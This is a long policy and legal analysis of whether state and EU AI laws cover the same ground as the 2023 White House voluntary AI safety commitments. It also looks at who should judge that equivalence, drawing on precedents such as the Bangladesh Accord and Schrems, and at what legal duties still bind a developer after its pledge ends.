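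The state laws fully cover three measures: having security practices for weights, publishing the model's intended uses and publishing the restrictions on its use. The EU column has no full marks for public reporting because most of the information goes to the AI Office or business customers. The Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

SB 53 therefore deals with 63% of the pledge's subjects but fully requires only 10% of its measures. A company could raise the first figure to 100% by counting the three headings under which the White House grouped the eight commitments (safety, security and trust), because SB 53 has provisions under each. All three figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one should also say what it counts.

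So far, the choice between counting subjects and counting measures matters less for the end clause than these figures suggest. Five subjects out of eight is not "substantially the same", so none of the three laws ends the pledge on either count. Only counting by headings would end it, and headings as general as "trust" are too vague to be issues. The choice between subjects and measures would matter only for a law that touched nearly every subject but left out most of the 30 measures.

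Both counts weight every measure equally, so joining a forum counts for as much as bringing in outside testers. Seven of the 30 measures belong to the two commitments least connected to dangerous models. Without those seven, 12 of the remaining 23 measures are absent from the state laws. For judging safety, the list of absent and partly covered measures is more useful than the total, because readers can check it for the few whose loss would matter.

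### Whether several laws together fill the gap

Companies usually face more than one law, and the laws can complement one another. Scoring each measure by whichever of the three laws covers it best gives 6 covered, 11 partly covered and 13 absent. The improvement comes from combining California's and New York's rules on publishing a model's uses with Europe's rules on testing and security.

All three leave out the marking of AI-made media, but other rules cover it. The pledge has four measures on this: marking audio, marking images, offering a tool that detects the company's own content, and working with others on a common technical approach.

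California's AI Transparency Act, a separate law from 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their makers must embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no minimum number of users and requires providers to mark artificial audio, images, video and text in a way that machines can detect. People who use these systems must also clearly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

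These rules move three of the four marking measures from absent to covered, leaving only the promise to work with others absent. Across all the laws, 9 measures are now covered, 11 partly covered and 10 absent. The Commission's marking code does not change these totals. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes it as practical steps for complying with Article 50, and companies can choose whether to adopt it.

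That total holds only for products that all the laws cover. Consider three invented image generators:

- One has five million monthly users and is available in California and the EU. Its maker must mark the images and offer a detection tool.
- Another is available in both places but has 200,000 users. Its maker must mark the images under EU law, but California's duty to offer a free tool does not apply.
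- The last has 200,000 users and is available only in the United States. Neither law requires anything of its maker.

A company that had pledged to mark images from all three products could correctly say that the law now covers both marking and a detection tool. But it could still drop the tool for the second product and both measures for the third. Marks from different laws can be added together only for a product subject to all of them.

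The combination also achieves less here than it first seems to, because California's law alone covers three of the four measures for any system large enough to fall under it. The EU mainly extends marking to smaller systems, and to text, which the pledge never covered.

### A narrower law can be the stronger one

A law that is narrower than a pledge is weaker only if it does less to make companies comply with what it covers. SB 53 is clearly narrower than the White House pledge, but it is stronger in almost every respect on the subjects they share.

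The law also adds several duties that the pledge never contained. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may in future meet this duty by following an equivalent federal rule instead. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish and justify the new version within 30 days.

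Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents get legal protection if they report a serious danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

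SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the same marks on all 30 measures, so they are equally narrow. They are not equally strong.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
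| Power to add detail | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature | A dedicated office can write rules and consider further reporting duties |

New York's law is stricter on deadlines and repeat offences, so someone worried about slow reporting would prefer it. Someone worried about concealment would prefer California's, which is better at getting information from inside a company. Counting the measures would not reveal this difference, so the sixth point needs its own column.

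In both states, the fines for breaking the framework and reporting rules apply only to large developers, so a smaller company with a sufficiently powerful model still has duties but doesn't face those fines. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

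Both states can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company can make a partly covered measure binding by writing it into the framework. If the framework promises three weeks of outside testing for each model, skipping the tests breaks the law. But the company can end that duty by rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons.

Legislators in California and New York both dropped outside audit requirements as they narrowed their AI safety bills. To meet opponents' concerns, California legislators removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's final RAISE Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations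 (RAISE Act)*.

California has since passed SB 813, which creates a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework. The state has until January 2028 to certify the assessors, according to his *California is deciding who may verify AI*. SB 813 may make outside testing easier to buy, but it does not require anyone to buy it, so the mark for outside testing stays at "partly".

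The narrower law may improve on what companies were doing to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues gave the signatories an average score of only 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Even allowing for security measures that companies kept private, a legal duty to have security practices, describe them publicly and follow them is worth more than a detailed promise that most signatories gave no public sign of keeping.

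### The date of the comparison

Each mark depends on the date because a law's duties may start long after it passes. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The original RAISE Act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it, but the amended version starts on 1 January 2027. The New York column is 0 / 0 / 8 in December 2026 and 0 / 4 / 4 a month later. If a company dropped its pledge to follow a practice in autumn 2026 because New York had passed a law requiring it, that law would not yet oblige the company to continue the practice.

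In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. It did not roll back any rules already in force, and it added two prohibitions. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say simply that the Act was delayed.

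The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the European column in both tables is unaffected. The marking rules also kept their start date of 2 August 2026 (Cobalt, 2026).

The delay does matter to a company that counts by subject and relies on the AI Act as a whole. Suppose a foreign law could end the White House pledge. The Act's duties for general-purpose models deal with five of the eight subjects. Article 50 adds marking, and the high-risk rules add bias, because they require developers to check their training data for it. Under the original timetable, the Act would have reached seven subjects in August 2026, which is close enough to "substantially the same" for a company to argue that its pledge had ended. After the Omnibus, it reached only six, and bias has to wait until December 2027.

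The Omnibus also widened the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That change took effect at once, but it doesn't add to the count of subjects because it allows checks for bias without requiring them.

Start dates can differ between products under the same law. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A developer may have full duties for its newest model and none yet for an older one that millions of people still use. The simplest approach is to fill in the table twice for each product, once for the duties that apply today and once for those that will apply when every adopted rule has started. Where the two versions differ, only the pledge covers the measure until the legal duty starts.

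## Who decides whether the law covers the same ground

None of the AI laws compared so far covers substantially the same issues as the 2023 White House pledge, but the pledge doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a law does. If a signatory decided that California's SB 53 was close enough and stopped its outside testing, no official, court or committee would be responsible for checking its reasoning.

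### Can a company end the pledge whenever it likes?

A critic could argue that the missing judge makes the pledge worthless:

1. The pledge ends when regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.
2. The text gives nobody the job of deciding whether this has happened.
3. Each signatory therefore decides for itself.
4. The words are so vague that a signatory can always find some law that fits them.
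5. Each signatory can therefore end its pledge at any time.

The first two steps are correct, but the third does not follow. Most contracts do not name an interpreter, yet neither side has the right to choose the meaning. A court asks what the words reasonably mean. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* also contains a hint about what single companies may do. The sentence after the end clause allows "individual companies" to make additional commitments, but the drafters gave them no matching power to subtract from the pledge.

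The fourth step is exaggerated, because today's laws fall well short of the test. A future federal law that dealt briefly with all eight subjects would be harder to judge, because honest readers could disagree about whether it met the test. The company's own reading would then prevail unless someone had the will and the legal grounds to challenge it in court, and it is uncertain whether anyone would have those grounds for a promise of this kind.

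The risk of criticism from customers, staff and legislators gives companies some reason to keep their safety pledges. But a company can drop a pledge without announcing it, and outsiders cannot see, for example, whether it still runs a programme against insider threats. Companies also attract less blame if they all drop their pledges on the day a law takes effect.

The government could also object, and a company that sells to federal agencies would probably listen. But the administration that negotiated the pledge has left office, and its successor has its own agreement with the developers and little reason to defend the pledge.

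The critic is therefore wrong about what the pledge permits and nearly right about what a company could get away with.

### Five arrangements that name a judge

Governments, banks and unions have all used an *equivalence test*, a rule for deciding whether one set of requirements may substitute for another. The table compares five examples, the first two from privacy law. The Equator Principles are voluntary standards that banks apply when they finance large projects such as dams and pipelines.

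| What replaces what | Test | Who decides | Procedure | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial privacy law replaces Canadian federal law | "Substantially similar" | Federal cabinet | An order, after public comment and advice from the Privacy Commissioner | Ordinary court review |
| A foreign country's data protection replaces the EU's | "Essentially equivalent" | European Commission | A decision, after an opinion from data protection authorities and a vote by member states | The EU's courts can annul it |
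| A federal rule replaces California's AI incident reporting | "Substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" | State Office of Emergency Services | A regulation, after which each developer declares that it will use the federal rule | None in SB 53, though courts can review state regulations |
| Local law replaces international standards under the Equator Principles | Robust laws and institutions | The banks' association | A published list of countries | None |
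| A state regulator replaces private factory inspections in Bangladesh | "Rigorous conditions" | A joint monitoring committee | Unanimous agreement | In practice, Bangladesh's courts took over |

### Privacy law in Canada and Europe

Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has applied to businesses across the country since January 2004. The cabinet can exempt businesses from it within a province that has a substantially similar law. Under criteria that the federal industry department published in 2002, the provincial law should contain the federal law's ten privacy principles, give an independent body the power to investigate, and limit the use of data to appropriate purposes.

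The Privacy Commissioner advises the cabinet but does not decide. In 2003 the then commissioner, George Radwanski, told British Columbia that its privacy bill had grave deficiencies and could not count as substantially similar. The cabinet recognised the finished law in October 2004, by which time Canada had a new commissioner. Businesses in the province had to obey both laws for the nine months before recognition, which was inconvenient but left no gap in protection. The exemption is also partial, because federal law still covers banks, airlines, telephone companies and data that crosses the province's border.

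The European example is less favourable to letting an official body decide. EU law restricts sending personal data abroad, and the easiest way to satisfy it is a finding by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. In 2000 the Commission made such a finding for American companies that certified their own compliance with the Safe Harbour principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that American surveillance left Facebook users' data exposed. His case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the finding in October 2015.

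The court held that "adequate" means essentially equivalent to the protection people have inside the EU. A foreign country may use different means, but they have to be effective in practice. For an AI pledge, this test would be a third option besides counting subjects or measures. If a law required testing for weapons risks but didn't require outside testers, a judge would ask whether the methods it did require were as good at finding the dangers as those in the pledge.

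The Commission adopted a replacement called Privacy Shield in 2016, and the court struck it down in July 2020, partly because Europeans had no independent tribunal in the United States to hear complaints about surveillance. The Commission had now twice accepted protection that the court found insufficient. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to a third arrangement in September 2025. The Commission also had an interest in keeping data moving, since much transatlantic trade depends on it. The court corrected both errors, but the first correction came fifteen years after the Commission's finding and depended on one persistent complainant.

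### California's test for federal rules

SB 53 allows a federal rule to replace only one of its duties, the reporting of critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead of the state's.

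Including guidance documents is unusual because guidance is often voluntary. Under the statute, reproduced by GovBuddy, a developer that chooses to follow a designated document and then fails to meet its standards has violated California law. The state's clause can therefore make a voluntary federal standard binding. If the federal document stops meeting the test, the office must withdraw the designation, and the ordinary state duty then applies again. The White House clause has no similar provision for restoring state duties.

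The federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state might not learn of incidents in its own territory. New York's amended RAISE Act addresses this weakness by requiring developers to send the state regulator a copy of each federal report when they file it, as Cooley notes.

Illinois went further in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency management agency must consult the Attorney General and designate any federal rules that match the state's requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as broader than the other two states' clauses, which cover only reporting. It is also harder to satisfy, because a federal law with excellent incident reporting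 and no audits could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

No public decision has yet tested these clauses. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to submit incident reports and risk summaries but mentions no designated federal rule. The office's main expertise is in emergencies rather than AI, so a close case would be difficult for it. It could compare reporting deadlines and definitions, but it would need different staff to decide whether two methods of testing a model catch the same dangers.

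### The banks' list of countries

Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003. Under the fourth version, which took effect in October 2020, a bank normally checks a project against the international standards of the World Bank Group. If the project is in a "designated country", the bank checks it mainly against local law instead. The signatories' association publishes the list of these countries, which are supposed to have strong environmental and social laws and the institutions to enforce them.

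In practice, a country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and appears on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. The test is quick and predictable because nobody has to compare hundreds of national laws, and a bank cannot change the result to suit a profitable client. But a country's wealth is a poor substitute for comparing the laws themselves.

The Dakota Access Pipeline exposed the problem in 2016. Several Equator banks helped finance it, and because it was in the United States, compliance with American law was enough to meet the principles. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the authorities had not properly consulted it about a pipeline close to its reservation and water supply. After the protests, the banks' association revised the principles. It kept the list of designated countries, but banks must now consider whether a project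 in one of them carries particular risks that call for the international standards as additional guidance.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and trade unions responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands, and the brands had to stop buying from owners who refused to make repairs. Joining was voluntary, but the agreement bound those who signed. It started with 40 brands and had 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

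The brands and unions planned to hand the work to the state eventually, on terms set by their second agreement, the 2018 Transition Accord. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 100 brands sign 2018 Transition Accord in Bangladesh*, the private inspections would continue until 31 May 2021 unless a joint monitoring committee agreed unanimously that a national regulator had met the conditions for taking over sooner. This test was demanding because the regulator had to exist and be able to do the job, and any committee member could block an early handover.

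The candidate was the Remediation Coordination Cell, a government unit set up in May 2017. In August 2018 the labour ministry and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, presented indicators of its readiness. These included a secure budget, enough staff, a public database and a record of fining or closing factories that did not make repairs.

Four campaign groups examined the unit's record in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Government’s Safety Inspection Agencies Not Ready to Take Over Accord’s Work* (2019). They found a large difference:

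- Factories under the Accord had completed 89% of their required repairs. The government's published averages for its own factories ranged from 29% to 37%, and one of its databases put 346 of 400 factories at 20% or below.
- Since 2013, the Accord had received 1,152 safety complaints and the government 18. The government did not guarantee that workers who complained would remain anonymous.
- Half of the 114 factories that the Accord had expelled as critically unsafe were still open under the government's programme.

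The government unit also had no responsibility for worker training, complaints, boilers or factories in the special export zones, so it would have left these areas uncovered even if it had performed perfectly. The Accord already handled all of them except boilers, for which it had begun a pilot that found defects in all 35 boilers inspected.

The campaign groups were not neutral, since all four had signed the original Accord as witnesses. Part of the difference in repairs probably came from pressure by the brands, because an Accord factory that refused to make repairs could lose its largest customers. But a full handover to the state would have removed that pressure too, so any prediction of what would have followed should include its loss.

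The government acted without waiting for the committee. According to The Daily Star, it had claimed since 2018 that its inspectors could take over. The High Court ordered the Accord to stop operating in Bangladesh by 30 November that year. Mirdha (2018) reported in *Bangladesh* that in October the government refused an extension and said the Supreme Court had left no room for one. That month the Accord gave the state unit its first 20 factories. These were an easy start because all had completed the repairs identified in their initial inspections and none still supplied an Accord brand (The Financial Express, 2018).

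The appeal court extended the deadline several times while the two sides negotiated. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the Accord proposed a transition of 281 working days, with conditions, and the labour ministry replied that 160 would be enough. By then, much of the bargaining was about how long the transition would last. On 7 April 2019 the court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office, then postponed the matter to 19 May after the Accord's lawyer appealed.

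IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations in the Accord, says the court made clear that it would grant no more extensions. A few days before the May hearing, the Accord reached a deal with the garment manufacturers' association, and the court accepted it. The Accord would operate for another 281 working days and then pass its work to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, according to the Accord's statement in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019). In BenarNews' *Bangladesh Court Gives Watchdog another Year Overseeing Safety at Garment Factories*, a government lawyer said the government welcomed the result.

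The handover took place on 1 June 2020, a year before the Transition Accord was due to end. It was based on the deal that the court had accepted, rather than on a finding by the committee that the state was ready. The work went to the council, a private body that brands, unions and manufacturers run together, rather than to the state. Factory owners therefore gained a share of control over the inspections of their own factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign complained in *Questions raised after agreement reached on Bangladesh Accord* (2019) that the deal left vital features of the new body unclear.

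The practices lasted better than the procedure for ending them. Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020) records that the final agreement kept the Accord's policies and its full public disclosure of inspection results. The International Accord's *RSC* reports that the council also took over the Accord's local staff and operations. Brands and unions signed new agreements in 2021 and 2023 that kept the brands committed to the programme, and the International Accord (2023) lists inspections, training, complaints and public reporting among the council's continuing work. These sources give commitments and descriptions, so they don't show whether inspections stayed as strict under the council.

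The committee failed as a judge because the people who wanted the Accord gone had never agreed to follow the committee's decisions. The clause bound the brands and unions, but the state controlled whether the Accord could operate in the country. The inspections survived because the brands and unions gave up some control to negotiate a successor that the manufacturers and courts would accept.

### Accepting a pledge in place of a law

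Companies can also use equivalence in the opposite direction, by asking a government to accept a voluntary commitment as compliance with its law. OpenAI did this on 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Governor Newsom to consider developers compliant with state requirements "when they sign onto" a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, or when they have a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

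Under the proposal, no state official would compare the EU Code or the federal agreement with California's rules to judge whether they were equivalent. The letter also did not explain what would happen if a developer signed and then failed to do what it had promised. OpenAI would have met its own proposed standard almost at once, because it had announced a week before the letter that it intended to sign the Code and had committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models.

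Lehane argued that overlapping rules waste effort and that inconsistent state standards help Chinese competitors, which are unlikely to obey them. He also argued that federal and international bodies can conduct reviews that states cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He is right about tests of whether a model can help build a weapon. The argument is much weaker for the duties in SB 53, because a state doesn't need classified information to receive an incident report or check whether a company has published its safety framework.

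A developer that followed the EU Code would do more on testing and security than SB 53 requires, but would tell the public less. A federal testing agreement could be much narrower. OpenAI's, as Lehane described it, was for evaluating abilities relevant to national security.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the rules that suit the company best. That is a guess about motive, but whatever the motive, the proposal has a serious flaw, because OpenAI's letter left California no role in detecting or punishing violations. In the 2015 Schrems ruling, the court accepted that companies may certify their own compliance only if someone can do both.

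The law that Newsom signed seven weeks later allows far less substitution. Only a federal document can substitute for the state's requirements, and only for those on incident reporting. A state office must first compare the two.

OpenAI has since moved towards accepting binding rules. In July 2026, Lehane supported independent audits and matching state laws, but still wanted federal experts to do the highly technical reviews (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). A month later, the company asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, it called for mandatory national requirements (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

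Those positions leave open how a federal law should displace a state one. OpenAI supported a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm and would become inactive if Congress passed "overlapping" legislation, according to Tech News Day's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Overlap is much easier to establish than substantial equivalence, since two laws can overlap on a single point. A Senate draft would override state AI laws directly, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Doing so would remove the state duties without anyone having to find that the federal ones are as good.

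### Which judge to trust

The company that made the pledge knows the most about its own practices and can judge fastest. It can compare them with a new law in a few weeks, without disclosing its security arrangements to outsiders. But it saves money if it concludes that the law covers the same ground, which could bias its judgement. Its conclusion is more useful if it has to publish a measure-by-measure comparison before it drops any practice, because letting critics check the reasoning reduces this bias, though it doesn't remove it.

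A government has lawyers who can interpret the new law and the authority to make its answer binding. Its bias depends on the result it wants. The European Commission wanted data to keep flowing, and Bangladesh's government was vouching for its own inspectors. An administration that had just passed an AI law would have a similar reason to declare the law a full replacement for the pledge. The regulated industry could also gain too much influence over its regulator, a problem known as capture. The campaign groups in Bangladesh found that the state unit's draft procedure for dealing with uncooperative factories gave employers' organisations undue power. A state office with few AI specialists could come to depend on developers less obviously, by relying on their explanations of what a test can detect.

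Of the bodies that could decide, courts are the hardest to capture and the most likely to give detailed reasons. They are also slow, can act only when someone brings a case, and may decide a question other than whether the law covers the same ground. In Bangladesh, the campaign groups warned that the court could close the Accord's office without considering whether the state was ready to take over. Courts are better suited to reviewing another body's comparison of two testing programmes than to making the first one themselves.

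An independent panel could combine technical and legal knowledge, but none of the five arrangements lets one make the final decision. The nearest examples are the Canadian commissioner and the European data protection authorities, who advise while politicians or officials decide. Independent members would be hard to find for AI, because many of the people who understand frontier testing have worked for a developer, hope to, or earn fees from one. If the signatories appointed and paid the panel, it might be independent only in name. Excluding everyone with industry experience could mean that the members didn't understand what they were comparing.

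The signatories could also decide together. If ending the pledge required unanimous agreement, a company that wanted to cut costs would have to persuade every rival, including any that valued the pledge. But the sixteen AI companies share an interest in being released, and an agreement among competitors to stop spending on safety could raise problems under competition law. The Bangladesh Accord had a better mix of signatories because it included unions, whose members would be inside the buildings if the handover came too early. No signatory of the White House pledge represents the people its safety measures are meant to protect.

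Who decides matters less if the pledge stays in force until the decision is made. British Columbia's businesses followed two laws until the cabinet acted, and California's reporting duty continues until the state designates a replacement. In such cases, a slow decision means that companies duplicate some work. In Bangladesh, the Accord had to obtain another extension before the court's deadline or close. Under the White House clause, a company can stop following its pledge before anyone else has decided whether it was entitled to.

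## What still binds a firm after its pledge has ended

A clause that ends a voluntary pledge removes only the duties the pledge created. A company that drops its outside testers must still tell the truth about its testing, honour its contracts and take reasonable care not to injure people. A company that decides too early that its pledge has ended can therefore still be sued for what it does next.

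Most of these duties come from general law much older than AI. They differ in who can sue and in how far a company can protect itself by using a word such as "intend" in its pledge or by announcing that the pledge has ended.

| Ground | Who can sue | What they must show | Effect of "intend" or an announced end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); states, and often consumers, under state law | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Large |
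| EU rule on codes of conduct | Consumer authorities; in many cases consumers and competitors | The trader said it was bound by a code, then broke a firm and checkable commitment in it | Large |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who bought or sold | A false or half-true statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly | Large |
| Contract | The customer | A term, a breach and usually a loss | None, unless the contract refers to the pledge |
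| Negligence | People the company harmed | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that resulted from it | Small |
| SB 53's rule on safety frameworks | California's attorney general | The framework promised a step that the developer did not take | None, until the developer changes the framework |

### Statements to consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. But consumers cannot sue under section 5, and for a first offence the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a fine.

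The more specific a statement is, the easier it is to prove false. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive-practices law, and PPC Land reports two statements that the complaint quotes. OpenAI called safety "core to our mission" on its website, which a court could dismiss as self-praise that nobody relies on. It also told parents in advertisements that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, a claim that is either true or false. A promise that outside experts will test each model is closer to the advertised claim because it is also specific.

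The word "intend" gives a company a defence, because a statement of intention is false only if the company did not have the intention when it made the statement. A developer that intended in 2023 to keep its outside testers did not lie then, even if it changed its mind in 2026. The case against it would have to rest on a later statement, such as a web page that still describes the testing after it has stopped.

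The best-known American case on retroactively changing a promise is the FTC's 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway's privacy policy had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 the company began renting it to marketers. Two months later it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC called the rentals deceptive and the retroactive change unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, so no court ruled on the FTC's claims.

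Gateway's customers could not take back information they had already handed over. Most of the White House commitments, however, concern future models, and a customer who dislikes a change can usually leave. The Gateway case is a closer match for a developer that weakens its protection of data people have already uploaded, or one that sells a year's subscription by advertising outside tests and then cancels the tests partway through the year.

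Deception law also requires a misleading statement to be material, meaning likely to affect buyers' choices. Parents may choose a chatbot for its child protections, but few people choose one because its weights are hard to steal. The law is therefore badly suited to enforcing pledges that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

A company might also argue that it made its pledge to the White House, not to buyers. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had responded to criticism of its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The court held by four votes to three that consumer law could apply to these statements, because they were factual claims about the company's own operations that could influence buyers. Nike later settled.

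Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it says it is bound by a voluntary code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it, provided that the breach is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The commitment must be verifiable, and firm rather than aspirational. A promise to run a bounty programme would probably qualify, but a promise to prioritise research probably would not. The directive covers only sales to consumers, so it does not protect a business that builds on a developer's model. A company that has openly left a code no longer claims to be bound by it, but one that has left quietly and still displays the code on its website risks breaching the directive.

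### Statements to investors

The main American rule on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Investors who bought or sold shares must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because they relied on the statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue without proving reliance or loss.

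A company's safety promises can be grounds for a lawsuit by investors. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about its safety record and its commitment to safety. A judge let the case proceed, and Massey's new owner agreed to pay $265 million to settle it.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. A developer that stops outside testing and never mentions testing again is therefore fairly safe from such a suit, but it risks one if it tells investors about its "rigorous evaluation programme" without adding that outsiders no longer take part.

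A statute also protects listed companies' forward-looking statements, such as "we intend to continue", if they carry proper warnings. That protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, when the company can also be liable for a materially false prospectus without proof of intent. This could matter for OpenAI, which was weeks from an expected filing for a share offering when Florida sued, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

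### Contracts and agreements with governments

A bank or hospital that wants outside testing to continue can require it in its contract with the developer. The developer must then keep testing for as long as the contract lasts, even if the pledge ends. But if the contract only requires the developer to "comply with its voluntary commitments", that obligation ends when the commitments do. Many contracts also include a clause making them the whole agreement between the parties, so a customer can't easily rely on promises from the developer's website.

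Governments have a stronger position as customers. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach that matters to payment can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who knows of the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Such suits are one of the few ways outsiders might learn that a company has ended a practice they can't see, such as monitoring staff who handle model weights.

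Ordinary users have fewer legal options. After hackers stole data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, in November 2025, a Californian named Jon Woodard brought a class action that relied partly on an "implied contract" to keep users' data safe (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2025). According to Alston Privacy, OpenAI responded that its terms of use required each user to go to private arbitration individually. Woodard dropped the case in May 2026 but kept the right to bring it again (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach*, 2026). A class action over an abandoned safety pledge would probably face the same arbitration requirement.

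A regulator can also bargain for safety measures when a company needs its consent. OpenAI needed California's consent to restructure in 2025, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A new AI law would end that duty only if the agreement or the law provided for it.

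### Negligence

A person injured by a model can sue the developer for negligence. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. The pledge does not have to be in force, and an abandoned practice can still be evidence that the company knew of the precaution and could afford it.

The American judge Learned Hand set out the usual way of thinking about reasonable care in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if

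cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose outside testing of one model costs $300,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point. The testing then prevents an expected loss of $1 million, so skipping it looks careless. In most lawsuits these numbers are guesswork, but a developer that used to run the tests has invoices that prove the cost and old reports that show how often the tests found something serious.

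The developer has two good replies. The first is that many American courts admit a company's own rules as evidence but refuse to treat them as the legal standard, since otherwise a careful company would be worse off than one with none. The second is that it obeyed the new law. This helps, but obeying a statute does not normally prove reasonable care, because legislators often set only a minimum.

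The fact that every other developer dropped a safety practice at the same time is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

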